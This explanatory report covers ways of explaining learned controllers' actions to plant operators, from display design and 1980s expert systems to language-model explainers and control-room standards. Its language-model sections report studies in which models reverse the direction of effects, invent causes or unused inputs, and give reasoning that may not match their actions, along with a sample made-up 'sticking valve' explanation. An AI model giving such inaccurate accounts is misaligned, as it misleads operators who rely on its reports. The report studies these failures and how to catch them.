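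The diagram changed how students thought even after it was removed, but two days with novices can't show whether experienced operators would keep their skills for years. Earlier process-control experiments followed students for six months and found that they gained skill and knowledge with an ecological display. According to Borst and colleagues, however, some of those students learned only superficially because they didn't reflect on what the display showed. A plant would need to give operators time to practise with the region chart, for instance by predicting the controller's next move.

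### When the controller makes an odd move

A display of the plant can leave an odd control action unexplained. Suppose the reactor's controller opens the valve fully but cuts the feed by 1 t/h, twice what the limit requires. The arrow ends inside the region, 0.5 t/h below the corner, but the chart doesn't show the reason. The controller may be keeping a safety margin, or it may be responding to something irrelevant.

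Defenders of plant-centred displays can reply that the operator doesn't need the reason for a move to judge it. Knowing that the reactor will settle at a safe 148 °C and that the extra cut costs $50 an hour is enough to decide whether to leave the controller on for now and call an engineer in the morning. The chart also works when the controller fails to act and there is no move to explain. If the water is warm at night and the summer-afternoon policy doesn't respond, the reactor's point stays outside the region, and the operator can see that the feed has to come down to 9.5 t/h.

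This reply is mostly right, and a plant model is easier to test than a stated reason. But it assumes that the display uses all the relevant information the controller has. Suppose the warm water is still only forecast. After the controller's move, the heat balance shows the reactor cooling by 0.4 °C a minute, towards 142 °C, so the move looks like a mistake. The chart should therefore draw one edge for the present water temperature and another for the forecast, with the time when the change is due.

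The reply also fails when the display and the controller share a false reading. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, the controller cuts the feed by an extra 0.75 t/h. The edge on the chart drops by the same amount, so the unnecessary cut lands exactly on the corner and looks correct. The operator could discover the error only from an independent measurement, such as a second thermometer.

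## What did the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s explain to plant operators?

A plant display can show that a feed cut is safe without showing why the controller made it. Decades before learned controllers reached plants, expert systems could print the reasons for their advice. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as if–then rules and uses them to produce its advice, so it can answer a question by printing the rules it used.

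### Replaying the rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes its two main commands. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see what the answer would be used for. The HOW command showed where a conclusion had come from.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, along with the rule that links the two. Typing WHY again moves up a level, to show that the category helps identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down, to show where a fact came from. The program prints the rule behind the fact, or "You said so" if the doctor entered it earlier.

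MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether each rule succeeded. If a rule failed, the record showed which condition had not been met, so the doctor could also ask why the program had not reached a different conclusion.

A rule-based controller for the reactor might store this trace:

1. Add the forecast warming to the present temperature. 146 + 8 = 154 °C.
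2. If the result is above 150 °C, open the cooling valve by two percentage points for each degree of excess, as far as it will go. The valve needs eight points but has four, so it opens fully and removes 2 °C.
3. If the valve is fully open and some excess remains, cut the feed by 0.25 t/h for each degree. 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 t/h.

An operator who asks how the controller arrived at the feed cut sees rule 3. If the operator then asks how it got the remaining 2 °C, they see rule 2, and one more question shows them rule 1, the thermometer and the forecast. The operator can also ask why the controller made no cut a minute earlier. The answer is that without a forecast, rule 1 gave 146 °C, so the condition in rule 2 was not met.

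### What the trace leaves out

The trace is faithful because these rules do control the valve and the feed. But it omits the fact that the reaction releases heat, which is why cutting the feed cools the reactor. It also doesn't include the reason the valve comes first. If a new feedstock released half as much heat per tonne, cutting the feed by 0.25 t/h would no longer cool the reactor by a full degree. The trace would look the same, and an operator who knew only the rules would have no reason to doubt it.

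Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN worked without that fact, so nobody had put it in, and users could not get it by asking WHY.

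Clancey identified three kinds of missing knowledge. Support is the cause behind a rule, such as the damage to teeth. Strategy is the plan for what to consider first. Structure is the classification used to apply a general plan to a particular case, such as the division of an illness's causes into common and unusual ones. For the reactor, the support is the heat of reaction, the strategy is to use the cheapest remedy first, and the structure is the classification of cooling water as free and lost feed as expensive.

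MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so often the only reason it asked a particular question first was the number of the rule behind it.

Adding the reasons is hard because doctors often couldn't say why their own rules were right, or answered slowly and tentatively. A causal explanation can also go on indefinitely, and the one for tetracycline could continue down to the chemistry of bonding. Clancey chose to stop at ideas the reader already knows. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection and multiplies. A plant display could likewise stop at the heat balance, which operators already know.

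### Keeping the reasons from the design

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to record the reasons for a program's steps while the program was being written. His example was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use an early version and ask questions aloud. They wanted to know how it made its calculations, why its actions were sensible, and what its questions meant. One user, asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, didn't know whether "stable but abnormal" counted.

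The early version could answer only the first kind of question. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list of "reasons of reduction". Both statements were true, but much of the output described the program's record-keeping, and none of it stated clearly that the dose would fall.

XPLAIN generated the dosing program itself from two separate stores of knowledge, medical facts and general methods. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can be fatal. One method was to look for any condition that worsens a dangerous effect of a drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN searched the facts for such conditions, found low potassium and high calcium, and added a step to the program for each. It also stored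 the whole derivation, from the goal of giving digitalis down to the individual instructions.

When the finished program asked for a patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it could therefore describe the danger to the heart and say that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When it next asked about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation and noted the similarity to potassium. Swartout calls these explanations superior, and his examples support that claim, but examples can't show whether doctors would catch more of the program's mistakes.

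XPLAIN still did not explain the size of a reduction, because the developer supplied the numerical weights by hand. In a plant, a derivation that included the reactor's gain of 4 °C per t/h of feed could also justify the size of the cut, 0.25 t/h per degree.

### Expert systems in the control room

FALCON, the chemical company DuPont's first on-line expert system, diagnosed faults at a nylon plant in Texas with about 650 rules and 31 measurements. Stanley (1991) reports in *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems* that in its first months it caught five of the six real faults of the types it covered. It also gave false alarms, because noise and slowly drifting thermocouples caused errors in its energy balances. A rule trace for one of these false alarms could have been correct at every step but started from a wrong temperature reading. The engineers made FALCON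 wait to announce a fault until it had detected it repeatedly, which left operators less time to respond.

PICON and ESCORT were two other real-time systems of the mid-1980s. *Expert Systems in Process Control* (Moore, 1986) describes on-line advice to operators at several plants, and *Expert Systems for Process Control Rooms* (Sargeant, 1986) presents expert systems as a way to capture the experience of many experts. There is little public evidence of what operators asked such systems to explain.

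The record is better for G2, a toolkit for building real-time expert systems. Most of Stanley's cases are successes, but he worked for Gensym, which sold G2.

| Plant | What the system did | What operators could see | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norske Skog paper mill, Norway | Recommended changes to improve paper quality | Predicted effects of its changes and of their own | Less paper outside specification |
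| Monsanto chemical plant, Krummrich | Found faulty sensors, valves and control loops | Fault messages and a troubleshooting manual | Saved half of the $500,000 a year that interruptions cost |
| 3M waste incinerator | Said how long to burn each drum and when to shut down | Advice and a simulation for trying out changes | Averted two accidents |
| DuPont nylon plant, after FALCON | Balanced flows and controlled compositions | Response plans that appeared automatically | More uniform actions by operators |

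Of these systems, the paper mill's EPAK is the closest to a controller that an operator supervises. It chose changes to up to three settings at once, and an operator had to approve them. Stanley reports that its predictions were "very popular" and did much to win operators' confidence. Users could also inspect and edit the linear model used for the predictions. The model had different coefficients for each grade of paper.

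None of these case studies mentions an operator asking for a rule trace. Stanley also writes that operators in such systems routinely approved the recommendations, so that "the human acts as a random deadtime in the loop". Operators who approve nearly every recommendation have little use for explanations until something goes wrong. EPAK's popularity is therefore evidence that operators accepted it, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

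Cement-kiln systems such as LINKman went further and took over control. Kilns are hard to model and suffer large, unpredictable disturbances, but skilled operators can keep them near their best conditions and describe how they do it. *Expert systems in on line process control and fault diagnosis* reports that Haspel and Taunton (1986) and King and Karonis (1988) turned such descriptions into fuzzy rules that ran the kiln automatically. An experienced operator would recognise these rules, so a replay of them would tell that operator little new. A newcomer would learn from the replay what experienced operators did, but not why it worked.

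The European GRADIENT project treated explanation as part of a conversation. Alty and Johannsen (1989) write in *Knowledge-based dialogue for dynamic systems* that operators found the existing dialogues with control computers inflexible and unstructured. GRADIENT combined several expert systems. One responded quickly to faults, another gave support during failures, and a third monitored the operator's actions and compared them with known procedures. A dialogue system handled all communication with the operator.

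CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, records that the project demonstrated the complete system in October 1990 on the control of a power plant and a communication network. The engineering company ABB then began developing two of the modules for real control systems. The record gives no results from operators, so it doesn't show whether the dialogue improved their decisions.

### Why the explanations faded

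The best-documented reason plants abandoned early expert systems is that they were hard to maintain. Stanley writes that FALCON and similar systems could not keep up with constantly changing plants, and that nobody was using them by 1991. FALCON's custom code was also too expensive to develop and maintain. According to the survey of process-control systems, collecting rules took a long time because operators and programmers struggled to understand each other. The resulting rules applied to only one plant and were not guaranteed to be complete.

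These causes ended whole systems, and the explanations went with them. They don't show that operators disliked the explanations.

One response was to stop writing fault rules by hand. Lenz, Fickelscherer and Chester (2004), in *Solutions for Information Overload from Process Control Systems*, describe their company's FALCONEER software, which derives the rules from equations for normal operation. At a chemical plant owned by FMC, 24 mass and energy balances and three performance equations produced about 60,000 diagnostic rules. Nobody could read that many, but an operator can understand that a particular balance no longer holds. The paper's example screen shows a green button for each healthy instrument and an alarm for the faulty one, but not the rules.

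Commercial success also did not require readable rules. Foxboro advertised EXACT, a self-tuning controller, as an expert system. Stanley quotes a description of its program as "10-15 pages of FORTRAN or C, illegible to outsiders", but plants used the controller successfully in many applications.

Time pressure may also have led operators to skip explanations, but this is more speculative, and no study here measured whether it did. Stanley describes a NASA system for Space Shuttle flights, where a controller had less than 20 seconds to detect a booster problem, analyse it and act, too little time to question a chain of rules. The reactor's operator, however, has at least seven minutes, which is enough to read three rules.

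The idea that operators wanted to know the state of the plant more than the system's logic is also a guess, though a better supported one. EPAK's predictions were popular, and in Monsanto's internal studies operators had trouble understanding process data during major upsets. However, Stanley doesn't report a case where the same operators could choose between a prediction and a rule trace.

The decline may be partly due to the difference between a clinic and a plant. MYCIN's WHY command explained the program's questions to the doctor typing in the answers. A plant's computer reads most of its data from instruments, so it has fewer questions to explain.

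### A controller with no rules to replay

The literal equivalent of a rule trace for a neural policy is a list of thousands of multiplications that ends with a feed of 9.5 t/h. No operator could use such a list, although it would be perfectly faithful to the network. If engineers instead fit readable rules to the network and show a trace of those, the trace describes the fitted rules, and engineers need to test separately whether the rules match the network.

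Traces can still explain the parts of a controller that people wrote. On the Darmstadt heating network, the display could show "storage temperature left its band at 10:42, so rule-based control took over".

Swartout's approach carries over only in part. Engineers can record why the reactor has a limit of 150 °C, the reward penalty for exceeding it, and which forecasts the training covered. XPLAIN connected each instruction to such reasons through a written derivation. Reinforcement learning connects them to the controller's weights through training, which produces no derivation. The display can therefore show that engineers trained the controller to stay below 150 °C, but they must test the policy before the display can give this as the reason the feed fell.

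Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to a similar view of his own explanations of rules. He called them "post-hoc design rationales" that help people interpret a rule later and improve it, and no longer saw them as objective proof that the rule was correct. A record of the reward and the training range would have the same use.

Such a record must change whenever the controller does. Swartout warned that programmers can change a program and forget to update the hand-written text that describes it. If engineers retrain the reactor's policy on forecasts of up to 10 °C of warming, a label typed by hand may still show 5 °C. Software should fill in the label from the training files.

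GRADIENT's idea of watching the operator may be the most useful one when an operator takes over from the controller, because it doesn't depend on why the controller acted as it did. Suppose the reactor's operator switches the policy off and starts raising the feed back to 10 t/h. A program with a plant model could recognise that the operator is trying to restore production, and warn that the cooling valve is already fully open and that the temperature would settle at 152 °C.

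## Can language models explain control actions to operators?

MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules it had used. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, lets operators ask in their own words why the feed fell. It can write a convincing answer even without evidence about the controller, so the answer's reliability depends on where its reasons come from.

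Designers have used language models to explain control actions in three ways. In the first, other software computes the evidence and the language model only words the explanation, as in Hierarchical Causal Abduction. In the second, the language model chooses and runs the calculations itself. In the third, it receives only the plant's readings and infers a reason from its general knowledge.

| The language model's job | For the reactor's feed cut | What can go wrong |
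|---|---|---|
| Word computed evidence | It receives a table crediting the forecast with 0.5 t/h and turns it into sentences | The sentences contradict the table, or the table is wrong |
| Choose and run tools | It simulates the reactor with the feed held at 10 t/h and describes the plot | It picks the wrong tool or time, writes faulty code or misreads the plot |
| Guess from plant data | It sees 146 °C, a fully open valve and less feed, and suggests a cause | The cause makes sense for the plant, but the controller didn't respond to it |

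### Turning computed evidence into sentences

The best measurements of wording errors come from outside process control. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, computed SHAP values for 400 people for whom a model had predicted an outcome such as defaulting on a loan or failing an exam. Five language models then explained the three most influential inputs in each case. The table shows how often the language models correctly stated each input's value, the direction of its effect and its rank.

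| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied values well, but the small ones often reversed the direction of an effect. If such errors were independent, about one in 24 of Claude's explanations and nearly two in three of GPT-4o mini's would contain at least one reversed effect.

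Most of the wrong directions sounded sensible. In 86% of them, the language model blamed the bad outcome on an input that had counted in the person's favour. In one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with stability. When all three inputs were favourable, some models invented a problem, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties.

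In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had already provoked this error deliberately by reversing the direction of every effect before giving the table to four language models. Scoring goals, for example, appeared to hurt a football team's chances of an award. The models changed 15–31% of the reversed effects back to the direction that made sense.

This tendency is dangerous in a control room, because operators most need an explanation when the controller's real reason is strange. If the reactor's policy cut the feed every summer afternoon, a correct table would attribute the whole 0.5 t/h to the hour of day. A language model might cite warm cooling water instead, which would hide the fault. It might also misdescribe the chiller controller that Stobert and colleagues studied, saying that warmer return water made it more likely to start a chiller when it actually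 made it less likely.

Instructions don't reliably keep language models from adding unsupported information to their explanations. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), which covers fault diagnosis on the Tennessee Eastman process, includes the line "Do not invent numbers" in its prompts. But when Van den Bulck and colleagues told five models that the predictions hadn't used students' health, three still brought it into their explanations.

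Software can check an explanation after the language model writes it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model extract each input's rank, direction and value from the explanation, then compared them with the original table. The check caught all 60 explanations written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also sends the mismatches back for correction. Another option is to restrict what the language model can write. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), a separate program diagnoses faults from conservation laws, and the language model explains the result to the operator.

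### How TalkToAgent answers a question

A fixed table can't answer "what if the feed had stayed at 10 t/h?" For that, software has to run a new calculation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that does this for reinforcement-learning controllers. It uses five language-model agents, each a copy of GPT-4.1 with its own instructions:

1. The coordinator reads the question, chooses a tool and fills in details such as the time and the pump voltage. It returns an error if no tool fits.
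2. The coder writes a short program if the tool needs one.
3. The evaluator checks whether the simulated result matches the request.
4. If the program crashes or the evaluator rejects it, the debugger suggests a correction and the coder tries again, up to a set limit.
5. The explainer receives the plots and a description of the plant, and writes an answer of up to about 150 words.

One tool uses a fast version of SHAP to rank the inputs behind a control action. Another simulates the future and splits the expected reward by objective and by time. The remaining tools produce three kinds of counterfactual, meaning a simulation of what would happen if the moves or the controller were different.

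An action counterfactual holds chosen values for a chosen period, such as a feed of 10 t/h for the next 20 minutes. A behaviour counterfactual translates words such as "cautious" or "aggressive" into a number α and recalculates each move as

new move = previous new move + α × (original move − previous new move).

With α = 0.3, the reactor's feed would fall from 10 t/h to 9.85, then 9.75, then 9.67, instead of going straight to 9.5. Values of α above 1 exaggerate each change. Because the formula only reshapes the moves the policy originally made, it doesn't show how a more cautious controller would respond as the reactor got hotter. A policy counterfactual replaces the controller with simple rules, such as switching a pump between two voltages. The system rejects requests to use PID or MPC as the replacement.

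Kim and colleagues tested TalkToAgent on a simulation of four connected water tanks. A learned controller sets two pumps to hold the levels in the two lower tanks at their targets. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

The reported accuracy of 96.7% is for matching questions to tools, tested on 90 questions that the team generated and repeated ten times. The detailed results are 97.5% with a few examples in the prompt and 96.6% without. The smallest model scored 85–89%. Most errors came from requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle, so many were probably harmless. GPT-4.1 also filled in the details correctly every time. But an operator may ask something much vaguer during a process upset, such as "what's it doing?"

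Generating new policies was harder. The team made ten requests, seven times each, and counted a run as a failure if the system had no valid program after ten attempts. The debugger significantly reduced both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error. Kim and colleagues plot the failures but don't state a rate. The evaluator caught some programs that ran but didn't do what was requested, including one that didn't keep a pump at its maximum whenever a tank was low.

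No operator took part, and nobody scored the finished explanations. Kim and colleagues judged a few examples themselves and called them accurate. Two of the published answers suggest that this needs a proper test:

- After correcting an error in their SHAP code, they got a slightly different chart and explanation. The main conclusion survived, but the text written from the faulty chart had read just as smoothly.
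- One question was whether doing the opposite would have prevented a brief wrong-way movement in the first tank. In the team's own reading of the simulation, it helped that tank immediately but made the second tank worse. The generated answer was that it "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both. It was right to advise against the change but wrong about the tank in the question.

### The fuzzy framework's interface

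Yin and colleagues' language interface for their fuzzy rules gives the language model fewer choices. A planner decides whether the user wants an explanation of one state, an operating region or the controller's whole range. Other software then fits the rules, and an interpreter turns them into a report. An optional counselor answers follow-up questions using only the report, and an optional monitor warns of problems such as too few samples or a poor fit.

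With five language models small enough for modest hardware, the planner's overall accuracy on 1,000 generated requests ranged from 94.5% to 100%. All the wrong choices were on requests about an operating region, where the weakest model scored 84%. If the planner can't produce a valid choice, the system explains the whole range. An operator who asked about the latest move could then receive general rules without realising it, so the system's report should state its scope at the top.

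TalkToAgent is better for answering an operator's questions about a particular move because it can simulate alternatives. The fuzzy framework can describe the controller's general behavior, which TalkToAgent leaves for future work, and the fuzzy framework's monitor would be useful in either system. The fuzzy framework has as little evidence on users as TalkToAgent, because its only user was an imagined engineer.

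Even its sample report goes beyond the evidence. The pendulum rules give the size and sign of the force for each combination of angle and speed. The report adds that the force opposes the pendulum's motion, which is a reasonable inference about a pendulum on a cart but can't be confirmed from the rules alone.

### Guessing from plant data

Language models can be good at diagnosing plant faults. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) placed a language model above the basic control loops of a simulated Tennessee Eastman process. The model received calculated margins, trends and projections, then chose one of 12 listed diagnoses and an action. Other software checked each action before applying it.

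Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs, while the basic loops alone failed in 15. In each of those 15 runs, the model named the true cause at least once, although it could change its diagnosis during a run. A fixed table of rules protected the plant just as well but identified only two of the 15 causes.

The same model failed once when run with less reasoning. It diagnosed a sticking valve when the real problem was the mixture of reactants, and the plant tripped. All its actions had passed the software's checks, which did not examine the reasons for them.

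Even a correct diagnosis of the plant doesn't explain why another controller acted. A language model could correctly report that the reactor's cooling water is about to warm when the policy actually cut the feed because it was 2 p.m. If the language model itself chooses the moves, its written reasoning still doesn't prove why it chose them. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that such reasoning may not match the process that produced the action.

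### What control-system suppliers offer

Suppliers now sell or test several AI assistants for control rooms, but most do not answer questions such as "why did the controller cut the feed?"

Emerson's data sheet *Ovation Virtual Advisor* describes a chatbot used in power and water plants. The chatbot answers questions using manuals, support articles and the control system's history and settings. It also monitors the control computers for faults, such as high processor use or a full disk. The data sheet warns that answers may be inaccurate or incomplete. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* adds that local models keep sensitive data within the customer's security boundary.

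Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on the delayed coking unit, which processes heavy oil. The assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. That much warning would be valuable, but the announcement gives no count of false or missed warnings and doesn't mention a language model.

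Emerson's AspenTech comes closest to explaining a controller. AspenTech says people who don't understand an MPC's actions often restrict it or switch it off, which matches Boder's experience. Its AVA advisor for the DMC3 controller offers ranked recommendations and answers common questions, according to *Leverage Industrial AI to Enable Operators and Engineers*. *Meet AVA, Your 24/7 Aspen DMC3™ Virtual Advisor* describes how it analyses historical data and compares scenarios. Both documents focus on what to do next, and neither gives an example of the advisor explaining a past move. Emerson (2026) has since launched a broader AVA platform that combines language models with physical models.

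| Product | What it gives the operator | Where it runs | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovation Virtual Advisor | Answers from manuals and system records, help with computer faults | A dedicated local server | None |
| Experion Operations Assistant | Forecasts of abnormal events | Honeywell's control system, on one coking unit | Five forecasts, on average 12 minutes before an alarm |
| AVA for DMC3 | Recommendations for running an MPC | Alongside DMC3; hosting not specified | None |
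| AVA platform | Four advisors for operating decisions | Draws on data from the cloud and the site; hosting not specified | None |

An assistant can use a manual to explain what the reactor's high-temperature alarm means, and a forecast to warn that the alarm is coming. To explain why the controller cut the feed, it needs the policy, the inputs the policy received and a model of the plant, which more manuals won't supply. A plant that runs language models on local servers may also be limited to smaller ones, which made the most errors when putting SHAP results into words.

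### A good and a bad explanation of the feed cut

With the right calculations behind it, a language model could give the reactor's operator this answer:

> The controller opened the cooling valve from 96% to 100% and cut the feed from 10 to 9.5 t/h. The cooling water is forecast to warm by 8 °C, and at a feed of 10 t/h the reactor would then settle at 152 °C even with the valve fully open, above its 150 °C limit. Without the forecast, the policy would not have cut the feed.

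With only recent readings and a general knowledge of reactors, it might write this instead:

> The reactor temperature has been climbing for half an hour, and the cooling valve appears to be sticking. The controller has cut the feed to reduce the heat of reaction while the valve recovers. You can return to 10 t/h once the temperature levels off.

The bad answer is shorter and sounds like an experienced colleague. It also contains one true statement about the chemistry, which makes the rest more believable. An operator who followed its advice would send the reactor over its limit.

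| Statement | Computed or measured value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature has been climbing | Flat at 146 °C before the move | False |
| The valve is sticking | Requested position 100%, measured position 100% | False |
| Less feed reduces the heat | 1 t/h less feed lowers the temperature by 4 °C | True |
| The valve fault caused the cut | With the forecast set to zero, the policy makes no cut | False |
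| The feed can return to 10 t/h | Predicted temperature 152 °C | False |

The display can link each statement to the trend or simulation behind it and remove any statement without a link. This would catch the claim about the sticking valve. But suppose the answer were "The water will warm by 8 °C and the valve is fully open, so the controller cut the feed to protect the coolant pump." The temperature and valve position match their trends, but the claim about protecting the pump is made up. Any claim about a cause or purpose therefore needs a test that changes the supposed cause and reruns the policy. The reactor's policy has no input for the pump, so the display should delete that claim.

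### Reading during an upset

At four words a second, a 150-word answer takes almost 40 seconds to read, plus the time to type the question and wait. That delay is acceptable with seven minutes before the reactor crosses its limit, but less so if three other units are also in alarm. The operator should first see one line, such as "Water +8 °C forecast, valve 100%. At 10 t/h feed: 152 °C." A fixed template can fill in those numbers instantly, without the risk that generated text will include a made-up cause.

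The language model is more useful for follow-up questions. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a study in which five people could chat with a language model about the actions of a simulated rescue agent. They mostly found the chat unnecessary when the agent behaved as expected, but helpful when it puzzled them by exploring every room before rescuing anyone. An early feed cut is similarly puzzling to a process operator.

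People's preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants preferred a language model's account of an agent's decision path over a plain template, but they showed no significant preference between explanations with and without invented content.

These participants weren't plant operators, and none of the studies or supplier documents here reports testing whether generated explanations help operators. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better test, in which participants predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation and mark any explanation that seems invented. A plant could run the same test in its training simulator, insert the story about the sticking valve into some of the answers, and count how many operators put the feed back to 10 t/h.

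## What can be fitted onto an operator's screens?

Predicted paths, limit markers, warnings and written answers all take up space on a console that has little to spare. Brazier (2019) reports in *Control room design* that operators asked for their minimum number of screens gave answers from four to 12. He concludes that four normal-sized screens should usually be enough, because that is about what one person can handle. If an operator needs more, either the information is scattered across the displays or the operator has too much to watch. Each new explanation therefore has to replace something or stay hidden until the operator clicks to open it.

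### Standards for control-room displays

The current American standard for human-machine interfaces (HMIs) in process plants is ISA-101, *Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems* (ISA, 2015). The international standard IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (IEC, 2024), derives from it and is in its first edition. Both standards arrange displays in four levels, but neither provides ready-made screen designs. In Control Global's *Advice on implementing ANSI/ISA standards for operator interfaces* (2017), the DuPont engineer Bonnie Ramey explains that ISA-101 leaves colours and shapes to each site, which writes its own style guide before it builds any screens.

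| Level | What it covers | What operators use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything one operator supervises | Noticing problems, often with no controls on the screen |
| 2 | One major unit, such as a reactor | Common operating tasks |
| 3 | A piece of equipment or a control scheme | Detailed tasks such as start-up, and diagnosis |
| 4 | A single component or task | Troubleshooting |

EEMUA 201, now in its third edition, gives more detail about content. EEMUA, an association of equipment users, describes it as guidance rather than a standard. According to Brazier, whose firm rewrote it, an overview should show throughputs, a mass or energy balance and the state of critical equipment. He recommends trends for overviews because people notice patterns more easily than changes in a number. A display that gives a value should also show the target and the alarm limits.

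The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a research group led by Honeywell, uses a similar hierarchy in its own guidelines. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) describes the levels, which run from a console overview through area and equipment summaries to details.

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review nuclear plant designs against NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (fourth revision by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). Its criteria aren't legal requirements, and under the NRC's 2020 revision, reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

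There is less guidance on showing the state of an automatic controller. NUREG-0700 has a section on automation systems, but none of the ten clauses in IEC 63303 is devoted to them. The nearest advice in Brazier's account is to mark critical equipment as online, on standby or tripped. A plant can easily mark a learned controller and its fallback in the same way.

### Grey screens and the evidence for them

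Many early computer displays copied engineering drawings in bright colours on a black background. In one DuPont control room, Ramey found that the colour of the highest-priority alarm also marked devices that were merely closed or off. The high-performance HMI style draws pipes and vessels in muted grey and reserves strong colour for abnormal conditions. It also replaces many numbers with small gauges and trend graphs.

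Operators have often disliked these screens. Brazier isn't sure whether operators are just used to the old ones or the idea itself is flawed. As a compromise, he keeps bright colours for alarms and allows pastels for routine status. A learned controller's mode could be shown in a pastel, since being switched on is a routine status.

The case for a good overview is stronger than the case for grey screens. Nimmo (2006), in *HMIs evolve in process control*, recounts the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Pembroke refinery in Wales. Liquid could build up in the cracking unit whenever the flows in and out didn't match. Operators could easily see the feed rate, but the outputs were spread over five product streams and several displays, and no screen showed the overall balance. The investigators recommended an overview with mass and volume balances where appropriate.

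Tharanathan and colleagues tested two kinds of overview display with 18 refinery operators. The schematic overview laid out the equipment like an engineering drawing and showed readings as numbers. The functional overview grouped the same variables by purpose and showed each one on a gauge with its normal range and alarm limits. The operators watched recorded plant upsets while matching pictures of flags, a task meant to imitate other work at the console.

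| Measure | Schematic | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the plant that operators detected | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Correct answers about the plant's state | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The flag scores didn't differ, so operators hadn't simply paid more attention to the functional overview. Even with the better display, they missed more than two-thirds of the changes. The display's advantage in detecting changes was smaller in complex upsets, perhaps because the gauges became visually overwhelming. The displays differed in both layout and gauges, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The operators also didn't control anything, so the result is limited evidence about a takeover.

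A later study suggests that the best display for noticing a problem may not be the best for understanding it. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, tested three overview displays from ASM design teams with 48 experienced operators. One, called Calm Water, marks a variable only when it deviates from normal, using a coloured tag that sits further from the centre line the larger the deviation. Operators performed best overall with this display. A design with a differently shaped gauge for each kind of variable produced the slowest responses and the highest workload, though it had some benefits for awareness of the plant. These results are a reason to keep the overview sparse and put the explanation on a lower-level display.

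### A display budget for the reactor

Suppose the reactor's operator supervises eight units, each with a learned controller. One of the four screens shows the overview, one shows the alarm list, and two are free for work. The reactor takes up an eighth of the overview. Eight permanent explanation panels would fill the two work screens and leave no room for running the plant.

Time is just as limited. If the cooling water warms by 8 °C and the controller doesn't respond, the reactor passes 150 °C in seven minutes. An alarm at 148 °C would sound after about three minutes, leaving the operator four. Emerson gives a typical target of one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes, so on a normal shift the operator could spend all four minutes on the reactor. But the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends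 when the rate falls below five. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has an average of one minute for each.

The budget below is built around that minute. The reading times are assumptions that a plant should check in its training simulator.

| Place | What it shows about the reactor | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Overview (level 1) | Controller mode, nearest limit, unfamiliar-state flag | 5 seconds |
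| Unit display (level 2) | Predicted temperature, active limits | 20 seconds |
| One click away | What-if simulation, the controller's objectives and training range | 1–2 minutes |
| Engineering tools | Attribution charts, surrogate rules | No fixed limit |

The first two rows leave the operator 35 seconds to make a move and check its effect.

The overview should show the mode because the operator has to know whether the learned controller, its fallback or a person is running the reactor before deciding to take over. A nearest-limit field that showed only the smallest margin would show the valve, which has no travel left after the controller's move, and hide the temperature. The overview should instead show the temperature's predicted margin, with a small mark for any valve that has reached the end of its travel.

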